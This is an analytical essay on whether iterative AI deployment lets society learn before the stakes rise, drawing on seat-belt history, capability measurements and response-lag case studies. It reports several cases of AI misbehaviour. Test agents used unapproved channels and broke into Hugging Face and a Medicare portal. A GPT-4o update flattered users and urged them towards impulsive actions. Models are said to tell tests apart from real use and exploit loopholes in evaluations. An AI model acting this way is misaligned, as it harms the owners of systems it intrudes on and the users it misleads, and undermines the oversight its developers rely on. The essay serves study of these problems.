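# Can society learn from early AI deployments before the stakes rise?

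## The argument and its terms

Iterative deployment means releasing AI systems in steps, so that experience with each release shapes the safeguards and rules for the next. Societies learned to manage the risks of cars, aircraft and power stations largely this way, by using them, watching what went wrong and correcting it. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has defended its public releases on similar grounds. Critics worry that AI improves too fast for the method to work. If people need years to notice a harm, understand it and respond, while new systems appear every few months, each lesson will be about systems that are already out of date.

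Unease about the pace is common outside the field too. The Irish Times' *Why do politicians want AI to go faster?*, a column of April 2026, reported a poll of US registered voters in which 60 per cent thought the use of AI was moving too quickly, 30 per cent thought the pace about right and 6 per cent thought it too slow. A poll cannot settle whether the majority is right, and "too quickly" runs several separate claims together. Set out as premises, the argument is this:

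1. AI is at an early stage, so present failures cost less than later ones will.
2. Learning from use takes time.
3. AI systems become more capable within that time, and the stakes rise with their capability.
4. Testing before release cannot replace experience of real use.

Therefore lessons arrive late, unless learning speeds up, developers limit exposure to new systems, or progress slows.

"Stakes" means the size and irreversibility of the harm that a failure or misuse could cause. The two do not always rise together. A faulty chatbot may mislead millions of people and still be easy to withdraw. By contrast, once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), nobody can recall them, as Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, noted in February 2026 in a summary of an international review of AI safety.

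Premise 1 relies on an unstated assumption. Failures that do little harm now are worth having only if they teach something about more harmful failures later, and a person could grant that today's mistakes do little harm while doubting that they resemble tomorrow's. Premise 4 also needs care. The same *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could escape notice. This is good evidence that testing misses things, but it doesn't show that general use is the only way to find them, since longer or better research might find them too.

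### The learning loop

In the learning loop, a harm occurs, and people detect it, explain it, choose a remedy and bring that remedy into general use. The response lag is the time the whole loop takes. The seat belt is a good example because its history is long and well dated, and few people now dispute the remedy.

Cars have injured people since motoring began. Detection requires someone to see a pattern in seemingly isolated accidents, and doctors were well placed to do so. According to the timeline in Consumer Reports' *Anatomy of the Modern Seat Belt*, they were urging carmakers in the 1930s to fit belts as standard. Their demand already implied an explanation, namely that much of the injury comes when an unrestrained body strikes the inside of the car. The US Patent Office had granted a patent for a vehicle seat belt in 1885, so the delay was not due to a lack of invention.

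Choosing the remedy took far longer and involved its own errors. Nash offered the first factory-installed lap belts in 1949–50, and Ford and Chrysler followed in the mid-1950s. In 1956 Consumer Reports tested lap belts and found that many failed basic tests of safety and durability. Volvo fitted the three-point lap-and-shoulder belt in 1959. US regulators required lap belts from 1968 and front shoulder belts from 1972, then in 1973 required a single integrated belt because so few people used the separate ones. In effect, the large loop contained smaller ones, each correcting the previous attempt.

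The next stage, general use, matters most for safety and gets the least attention. In 1976, observers found 19 per cent of Americans wearing seat belts. In 1984, New York passed the first state law requiring people to wear them. Another 28 states followed within three years, and by 1994 the rate had reached 58 per cent. In 2025 it was 91.3 per cent among adults in front seats, according to *Seat Belt Use in 2025* (2026), a survey by NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. Ignorance explains little of the delay. According to Marist Poll, a study commissioned by carmakers in the mid-1980s found that 86 per cent of Americans believed belts saved lives, but 41 per cent wore them. Congress had meanwhile limited ignition interlocks, devices that stop a car from starting until the belt is fastened.

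The response lag, from the doctors' appeal to majority use, was about sixty years, and more than half of it came after the modern belt was on sale. NHTSA estimates that a lap-and-shoulder belt cuts a front-seat car occupant's risk of fatal injury by 45 per cent, so the delay led to avoidable deaths. An earlier NHTSA report estimated that vehicle safety technologies of all kinds saved 115 lives in 1960 and 27,621 in 2012. Some of that rise reflects growth in driving, but most Americans in 1960 were going without protection that already existed.

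Seat belts still worked when they arrived decades late, because a sudden stop throws a body forward in much the same way in a car of 1994 as in a car of 1934. Under premise 3 (capability rises during the lag), we can't assume the same of remedies for AI. Suppose some measure of capability doubles every *D* months and the response lag is *L* months. By the time a remedy is in general use, the best systems score 2^(*L*/*D*) times as high on that measure as the systems that caused the harm. That factor is 2 if the lag is one doubling time and 32 if it is five. The formula doesn't measure stakes, because a doubling on a test need not double the possible damage, and a remedy may work on stronger systems as well as weak ones. But it shows why the argument depends on the ratio of lag to doubling time, since a long lag is harmless if the technology hardly changes, and rapid progress is manageable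 if society responds faster still.

### Two worlds

Two hypothetical worlds start from the same point and reach the same AI capability, one in twenty years and the other in two. If the response lag is five years in both, the slower world has time to complete four passes through the learning loop on the way, and the faster world has time for none. If the lag were sixty years, as with seat belts, neither would complete a pass, and the eighteen extra years would help much less.

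Levy Yeyati's *Too Fast to Adjust* (2026) applies this comparison to the labour market. It models two economies that end with the same share of tasks automated but get there at different speeds. Adoption follows an S-shaped curve with speed κ. If automation eventually displaces a share *A* of the workforce, the yearly flow of displaced workers peaks at *A*κ/4, while the total displaced is the same at any speed. With *A* set at 20 per cent for illustration, the peak flow is about 1.1 per cent of the workforce a year if adoption takes twenty years to go from 10 to 90 per cent complete, and about 11 per cent if it takes two. Displaced workers wait for places in a retraining system with limited capacity. As the queue lengthens, more of them give up and leave the labour force for good, so the faster economy permanently loses more workers.

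This is a theoretical result about jobs, and it assumes that people who give up never return and that the final level of automation is fixed. It also concerns how fast AI is adopted, whereas the safety argument is mainly about how fast the systems improve. But the mechanism applies fairly well to safety, because courts, regulators, hospitals and security teams can also handle only so much work at a time. A load they could handle over twenty years may overwhelm them if it arrives in two.

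The slower world gains something even if it doesn't use its time well. More than 14 per cent of people in the UK worked in agriculture and mining in 1920 and almost 1 per cent in 2016, according to The Irish Times. In many occupations that shrank gradually, older workers retired and younger ones did not join, which nobody had to plan. Safety lessons take more deliberate effort. Seventeen years after Volvo introduced the three-point belt, four in five Americans still drove without wearing a belt. People have to look for problems and research their causes, and someone with the authority or the incentive has to apply a remedy.

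Levy Yeyati's policy result is consistent with this. In his model, speed and retraining capacity are complements, so the best pace of adoption is faster when institutions are stronger. That pace is slower than the one firms choose, because they do not bear the burden of the queues they create, but it is well above zero, because delay postpones the benefits. A slow world that builds no capacity faces problems at a slower rate but gains little else. It may even be worse off in one respect if it spends the twenty years building its economy around a technology whose faults it never examined.

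### Collingridge, the pacing problem and the evidence dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described that danger in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) reconstructs his reasoning. To avoid a technology's harms, people must know about them and be able to change the technology. Early on they can change it but don't know the harms. By the time they do, Collingridge wrote, "control has become costly and slow". His example was the car. In 1908 its design and use were easy to change, but no one could have predicted smog or the effects of lead in petrol. Decades later everyone could see the effects, but changing the car meant changing much else that had grown up around it.

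Collingridge's answer was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, where mistakes come to light quickly and cost little to undo. The reasoning behind iterative deployment is similar. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, list obstacles to following Collingridge's advice: technologies become entrenched, competition narrows the options under consideration, experts grow dogmatic, and large projects with long lead times and heavy capital costs are hard to change. Croy objected that correctability costs money, and deciding how much to spend on it requires some of the foresight that Collingridge thought impossible. Someone who cannot foresee smog, for example, cannot estimate the cost of monitoring for it. Croy thought that people can foresee some of the consequences of most technologies, though not all. They could forecast the effects of the electric car in 1990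 far better than those of the petrol car in 1908.

The history of regulation is also evidence against the bleakest form of the dilemma. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that control often lagged and then caught up, as it did with car exhausts. In its account, nuclear power, which Collingridge considered the clearest case of his dilemma, has a good safety record apart from Chernobyl, because engineers could build in layers of protection and competent organisations ran a small number of plants. But the article counts catching up as success only where the harm is neither sudden nor irreversible. It also finds that technologies are harder to control when their capabilities are diffuse and loosely defined, which describes general-purpose AI rather well.

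Collingridge's dilemma mainly supports premise 4, that some effects show only in use. It supports premise 1 less than it seems to. Collingridge held that a young technology is easy to change, whereas premise 1 is that its failures do little harm, and a technology could easily have one property without the other.

The term "pacing problem" comes from technology law, where scholars were using it by 2011. Technology changes quickly, while legislatures deadlock, regulators' rules become harder to change with age and courts take years to decide. Some activities then fall under obsolete rules and others under none. This supports premise 2 (learning takes time), particularly for the last two stages of the learning loop, in which someone chooses a remedy and puts it into general use. The pacing problem is distinct from Collingridge's dilemma, although Adam Thierer, a critic of precautionary regulation,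 treats them as nearly the same thing in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018). He is right that they share causes, such as how quickly people absorb new tools and come to expect better ones, but each can occur without the other. A legislature may be too slow to act on a harm that everyone understood from the start, so the pacing problem can arise without any lack of knowledge. Collingridge's dilemma can arise even if a technology stops improving, because the technology could still be entrenched by the time anyone discovers its faults.

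The evidence dilemma is the most recent of these ideas and the only one framed for AI. As Bengio and colleagues describe it, AI systems gain capability rapidly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. A government that acts early may therefore entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. The dilemma connects premise 2 to premise 3 and adds a point missing from the bare argument, that hasty remedies have drawbacks too. The lap belts that failed their tests in 1956 are a small example. Bengio and colleagues are more guarded about premise 3 than the dilemma alone might suggest. They think it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically.

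### Who disputes which premise

Disagreement about AI and jobs follows some of the same lines. In *The AI Labor Debate*, Tawil sorts opinion into patient, alarmed and excited camps, and says one of their core disputes is over how fast AI progresses and how strong the barriers to adoption are.

On safety, some people think society has time, including the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology. This group disputes premise 3 because it expects the stakes to depend more on everyday use, which spreads slowly, than on capability in the laboratory. Those who think society learns best from wider use accept that learning takes time but dispute that the time is fixed, since more users doing more things should expose a fault sooner (learning by doing). Advocates of lab learning, who would rather study a system for longer before its general release,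 dispute premise 4. Those who think some lessons can only come too late dispute the unstated assumption that accompanies premise 1, because they doubt that failures in weak systems reveal the ways in which much stronger systems will fail.

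## How fast AI improves and how fast it spreads

The argument depends on AI being early enough that its failures still do little harm, and changing fast enough that they will soon do more. But AI can be early in one sense and late in another. It is early in capability if much stronger systems are still to come, early in use if few people and organisations rely on it, and early in scientific understanding if researchers cannot yet explain or predict how the systems behave.

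Early use does the most to limit the harm from failures. When few people rely on a system, few suffer when it fails, and its owner can withdraw it without much disruption. Being early in capability protects less, because a system that is weak compared with its successors can still do serious damage. Being early in understanding adds to the risk, because nobody can foresee the failures and it takes longer to explain them. *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives an example. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, "Sydney", behaved erratically in long conversations, apparently because its developers had not expected people to talk to it for more than a handful of turns.

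A chatbot with a billion weekly users is no longer early in use, judged by the number of users. If a fault seriously misleads one user in a million each week, it misleads a thousand people a week. The harm stays small only while people use the chatbot for things like recipes and polite emails, where a wrong answer does little harm and is easy to spot. It can grow without any new users if the same people start to ask about their medicines or let the system act on their behalf. So AI may still be early in the sense that matters for premise 1 (present failures do less harm), but the number of users is poor evidence either way, and how much people rely on the system is better evidence.

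### What the capability measures show

The best-known measure of capability progress is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it hires professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. METR runs each AI agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve, in which the chance of success on a task of length *t* is 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*). Here *h* is the 50 per cent horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80 per cent horizon is always shorter, at *h* × 4^(−1/*β*).

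OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50 per cent horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but its chance of success varied among tasks of similar length. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster, so it does not show how long an agent can work unattended.

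A METR researcher recalled in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the horizon doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. When she made her forecasts for 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and the old trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. A month later, she already thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative.

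Then METR's tasks became too easy to measure the best systems reliably. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. METR (2026) had enlarged the set to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 took a human eight hours or more. If a model solves most of the longest tasks, the results reveal little about the task length at which its success rate would drop.

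METR released a version with much longer tasks on 20 November. In the accompanying post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded that the capabilities relevant to AI R&D were also getting harder to measure. According to figures from The Information reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon grows about tenfold if society takes a year to respond. Measurement is also slow, since more than six months passed between METR's warning and the new tasks, enough time for nearly two doublings.

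The growth rate of the horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included, and doubling times moved by less than 10 per cent in every version. The horizons were much less stable, and a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The stability of the doubling times is reassuring for the ratio of lag to doubling time, which doesn't depend on the level of the horizons. The doubling time could still be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, which ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check.

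Progress may also be uneven even when the doubling time is steady. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. He found that difficulty hardly rose between tasks of about 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

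The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results on many benchmarks into one score. Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI, using an internal version of the index, puts its own gain at 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to a Russian news article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80 per cent horizon. By that rule, the horizon doubles every 4.3 months at Epoch's rate and every 3.7 months at OpenAI's. These results are close to METR's figure, but they don't independently confirm it, because the rule comes from the models on METR's chart.

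### Benchmarks, real work and stakes

Naam mainly argues that these charts exaggerate what AI can do in practice. He finds that AI can handle tasks of about 9 minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI with an 80 per cent success rate, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Horizons inferred from benchmarks are 41 and 33 times as long. According to METR, this is partly because its tasks have clear goals that a computer can check and suit someone with no background knowledge, such as a new hire, whereas most jobs depend on context and other people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations in the November update, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

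The apparent size of the gap depends on how much failure a user will tolerate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents succeeded at 46 per cent of the company's research tasks lasting two to four hours in October, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Someone who accepts failure about half the time can therefore hand over tasks of two to four hours, while someone who needs four successes in five can hand over tasks of about a quarter of an hour. The same figures suggest fairly quick progress on real work, because agents did better in October on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long. At a constant success rate, the length of task thus more than doubled in seven months. However, researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents in the meantime, and Naam finds that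 growth at the 80 per cent success level from June to October was slower than forecasters had predicted.

The harm from a failure depends on what people have connected the system to, how many rely on it and whether they can undo the result. Neither the benchmarks nor the companies' figures measure that harm. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the health-software company Epic that was built to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had none of the general abilities that METR tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. An agent that can do a week's programming may harm nobody if it runs on a sealed test machine.

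Stakes can also jump while the index rises smoothly. A model either can or cannot break a particular cipher, and one more point on the index may or may not change that. Capability still matters because it limits what a system could do, whether someone misuses it or it acts on its own. But the capability trends support only half of premise 3. They show that systems improve within a plausible response lag. Showing that the stakes rise too requires further evidence about use, access and reversibility.

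### How far AI has spread

How far AI has spread is hard to measure, because "use" covers both a question asked once a month and an agent that runs all day. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a study that found 40 per cent of US adults were using generative AI in August 2024. Most of them used it infrequently, so their use amounted to between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of work hours. The study also found that people adopted generative AI faster than personal computers. Generative AI reached 40 per cent of adults within two years of going on the mass market, while personal computers reached 20 per cent within three. But a computer was expensive, and a chatbot costs little or nothing to try. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI may well have spread more slowly than personal computers if intensity of use is taken into account.

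Surveys of firms have a similar problem. The US Census Bureau first asked businesses whether they used AI to produce goods or services, and later asked whether they used it in any business function, so its older and newer results do not form a single trend.

People who adopt a product don't necessarily use its latest abilities. Narayanan and Kapoor later pointed out that almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of its users used them on a given day. Many everyday questions don't need such a model, so the other users weren't necessarily missing out. But with so few people using the strongest models, society may learn little about them even from a product with hundreds of millions of users.

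AI companies are at the other extreme. In October 2026 the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, 62 per cent more than in September, and the heaviest-using tenth each used about $23,000 or more. A few thousand such people would barely affect an average across the economy, but they use the newest systems most heavily, and usually before anyone else can.

### AI as normal technology

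Narayanan and Kapoor's essay makes the fullest case that society has time to learn from early deployments. They call AI a normal technology, which they mean as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it. They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control. They also class electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term doesn't imply that AI's effects will be minor. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they expect it to transform the economy over decades.

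They reach this view by separating stages that people often treat as one. Methods, such as large language models, can improve very quickly. Applications, the products developers build from those methods, come more slowly. Adoption is slower still, because individuals and firms must change how they work before a product does much for them. Diffusion, the wider spread, may also require new laws and social norms.

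AI applications develop slowly wherever errors have serious consequences and developers can't simulate the task. AlphaZero, a game-playing system, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle, in which better technology allowed more driving, which produced better data. But developers could safely expand the driving only a little in each round, so the process took over two decades. Each organisation may also have to go through its own cycle of trial and correction, because much of what it knows is unwritten.

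Their main precedent for adoption is the electric factory. The economic historian Paul David found that for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric motors did little for productivity. Factory owners saw large gains only when they redesigned the whole building around the production line, which also meant training workers differently and giving them more autonomy.

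Safety-critical uses spread most slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor earlier listed about 50 applications in which organisations predict a person's future to make decisions about them, in areas such as criminal justice, insurance and child welfare. Most of these still relied on decades-old statistical methods such as regression. Complex models are harder to validate because nobody can anticipate every condition in which they will be used. Regulators slow their spread further, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with medical devices.

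Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's benefits and risks arise mainly when people deploy it, and much less when a laboratory develops it. On this account, slow adoption would leave time to learn. If an application spreads slowly compared with the time society takes to respond to problems, society can learn and respond several times along the way, however many new models appear. Organisations also tend to require good performance in minor tasks before they trust a system with major ones. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone gave it something important to run.

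The historical part of this case is strong, and the electric factory is a good warning against inferring social change from a benchmark. The claim about safety-critical uses is weaker. Epic's sepsis tool looked accurate in internal validation because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is how doctors treat sepsis. It was in effect using a doctor's diagnosis to predict that same diagnosis, yet hospitals adopted it. Cautious adoption gives society time to learn only if the checks along the way can find such faults. The list of 50 applications covers tools that institutions formally decide to install, but a doctor or a clerk can consult a general chatbot without any such decision.

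Slow adoption also leaves less experience to learn from. A hospital that waits ten years can learn from other hospitals only if some of them have already used a comparable system. If most wait, or skip several generations and buy the newest model, that model will have little track record in hospitals when they start using it.

Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis. They also acknowledge that regulators may be unable to step in before it is too late if adoption is fast enough, so they recommend watching the rate of adoption. They had seen no rapid adoption in consequential tasks, even where no regulation stood in the way. Diffusion over twenty years gives society time to respond only to harms that someone can trace to their cause, and Narayanan and Kapoor contrast self-driving cars with social media on this point. When a self-driving car crashes, people can usually trace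 the harm to the product. Cruise, a self-driving company with a worse safety record than its rival Waymo, lost its licence and fell behind. Researchers still dispute what social media does to its users, and regulators have been slow to act.

### Harms that do not wait for adoption

The most direct reply is that some harms can occur when AI has hardly spread. One capable user may be enough to carry out an attack, and a developer may cause an accident by giving a new system wide powers over the developer's own computers before releasing it. To prevent attacks, Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences outside the model. They argue that a model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish marketing from fraud, so email filters and browser protections have to stop the fraud. To prevent accidents, they say, companies can study a system from the inside and surround it with several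 layers of protection. They consider catastrophe from a system acting against its makers' intentions speculative, meaning that research may show that the true risk is zero.

The other reply concerns AI's effect on its own development. In autumn 2026, METR researchers spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that on well-defined tasks, Anthropic's models were improving at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times (figures summarised in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to the use of AI, but called that number very uncertain. If the whole frontier sped up this much, the horizon's doubling time would halve, and the horizon would grow a hundredfold during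 a one-year lag instead of tenfold.

There are good reasons to be cautious about this finding. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, say greater spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration, though METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes one sceptic who complained that the report "is missing too much". Ajeya Cotra of METR, who is among the most worried, also wanted far more concrete evidence.

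Narayanan and Kapoor would not be greatly troubled even if METR is right, because they expected automation to take a gradually larger part in AI research and say their argument holds however fast methods improve. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, takes the opposite view. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that the pace of progress matters for safety because "it determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase". Each side is right about some harms. Faster methods have little effect on a risk that depends on hospitals buying software, but a large effect on a risk that exists as soon as the model does.

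Much of the acceleration is also invisible to the public. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz observes that someone looking only at public models can argue that the pace has hardly changed apart from one jump, but that the speed-up becomes clear when METR adds unreleased models. Anthropic finished training three of these between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* This is a problem for iterative deployment, because the public can learn only from the systems a company releases.

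*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, depends on internal use of this kind. In it, a company automates its own AI research, and the decisive changes happen there before most of the economy has absorbed earlier systems. Kokotajlo and his colleagues therefore replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that slow adoption elsewhere would not delay the step they feared most. They also thought AI was spreading faster than the essay allowed, because professionals were taking up chatbots without waiting for their institutions. They pressed Narayanan and Kapoor to describe the world they expected in 2035 and 2045, but the two declined, saying that such scenarios make sense only within the other side's worldview.

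The two groups later published a statement of common ground. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until someone built strong AGI, roughly a system that matches human experts at almost any mental work, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it came in the near future. They also agreed that a secret burst of AI self-improvement inside a company would be bad and that governments should watch for one. Both sides can accept that society has time to learn from ordinary systems, which leaves a much narrower dispute about how soon strong AGI might arrive.

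Later events have not settled that. Mother Jones quotes Kokotajlo as saying in November 2026 that "the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all". Naam calculates that the original scenario overstated the length of real tasks AI can now do by a factor of more than 100. The size of that gap today matters less to the forecast than whether the length of real tasks AI can do doubles at METR's current rate. If it does, AI would close a hundredfold gap, which is about seven doublings, in a little over two years.

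### Job loss, cyberattack and laboratory accidents

Job loss depends almost entirely on how fast AI spreads, because a model that could do a translator's work displaces nobody until customers start to use it. Slow adoption therefore helps directly, as in Levy Yeyati's model, and employment figures can provide a warning while most people still have their jobs. But the losses may be concentrated in a few occupations, and a government that watched only total national employment would miss them. Narayanan and Kapoor note that copywriters and translators had already lost substantial work when the effect in most occupations was modest.

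Slow diffusion, which protects the translator, leaves the owners of vulnerable machines exposed to cyberattacks for longer. An attacker needs access to one capable system, and more people will have that access as cheaper and openly published models become capable enough. The defence works only once the owners have installed it, and they adopt new tools at the usual pace of institutions.

Late in 2026, for example, the US government and a group of companies including Amazon, Google and Microsoft urged a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. US security agencies had issued a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity, thezvi reported in *AI #197*. Anyone who could break a common form of encryption would threaten everybody who had not yet switched, and switching means changing software in a vast number of organisations.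 Narayanan and Kapoor argue that powerful AI often favours defenders, who can search their own systems for weaknesses before an attacker does. That is plausible for Google, which already uses language models to test open-source software, but a small hospital may learn of a weakness and still take a year to fix it.

An AI system can cause an accident inside the laboratory that developed it, before it has spread at all. Several hacking incidents involving autonomous agents in 2026 make this more than a theoretical possibility. Before release, there are no customer complaints, court cases or insurance claims to learn from, so the warning has to come from the developer's own tests and monitoring. That warning can be uncertain. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its mid-July models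 was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. By the time METR published this judgement in November, Anthropic had trained newer models. METR could make the judgement only because Anthropic gave METR's researchers access, and Mother Jones notes that such access still depends on each company's own policy.

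## How long it takes to find a harm, understand it and respond

Responses to AI harms have taken anywhere from a few days to more than seven years. The time varies partly because each stage of the learning loop depends on different people. A company can withdraw a product over a weekend, but it may take months to notice what the product did. If the remedy is a law, a parliament has to pass it.

The length of a lag also depends on the date it is measured from. A company that counts from the day it discovered a problem will report a much shorter lag than one that counts from the day the problem began.

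### A fault withdrawn in five days

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The rollout finished the next day, a Friday. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours, so the whole episode lasted about five days.

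Users could see the flattery themselves, and ChatGPT had 500 million of them each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI owned the model and ran it on its own servers, so it could withdraw the update without anyone else having to agree or install anything. It also still had the old version, so it could undo the change before it understood the cause.

OpenAI gave an explanation later, on 2 May. Its early assessment was that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but together had made the model sycophantic. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model in training learns to produce answers that score well on its reward signals, and people sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the new signal probably weakened the influence of the main one, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

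This case only partly supports the view that some faults show up only in real use. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said before the launch that the model felt slightly off. The company launched it anyway because its automated evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but OpenAI had no launch test for it. More careful work in the lab might therefore have caught the fault, but a larger user trial might not have, because the trial measured approval and flattery tends to win approval. OpenAI did learn from use how many people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been much less common a year earlier.

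### Months before anyone looked

In 2026, AI agents at several companies got into outside computer systems without permission. Most were being tested for hacking ability before release and lacked the safeguards of public products. The agents left records, but someone had to read them to discover the break-ins.

The best-known case is the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the main attack by OpenAI's agents began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alert followed on 19 July. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were responsible, and said so publicly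 on 21 July. It discovered its role 12 days after the main attack began, and after Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion.

The lag is much longer, about eight weeks, if it is counted from the first warning. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), an OpenAI team noticed in late May that agents were communicating through an unapproved channel and sometimes reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about related activity, and the staff on call decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. People had detected the behaviour but had not recognised where it could lead. In July the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

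The staff who let the test continue deserve some leniency, because security teams see many alerts and a company that stopped work for every one would do little research. But the June alert was more informative than an isolated alarm, because colleagues had seen the same behaviour a month earlier. OpenAI has acknowledged that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

The Medicare case did less damage, and its timing is unusually clear because the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives the sequence. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. On 18 June (19 June in Australia), the agent got into a portal that publishes Medicare statistics and retrieved both public and non-public files. OpenAI had documented the incident by 12 August, during a review of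 billions of agent runs that it began after the Hugging Face attack. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September, which was 84 days after the agent first got in, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*.

The email arrived in a public inbox that staff checked once a day, and they did not see it for almost 36 hours. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office learned of it on 19 September, and the public in the last week of the month.

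The portal closed 89 days after the intrusion. Up to 55 days passed before OpenAI had a record of the incident, and about 29 more before it wrote to the agency, which acted five days later. The government accounted for the smallest share of the delay, although people often blame governments for slow responses to technology.

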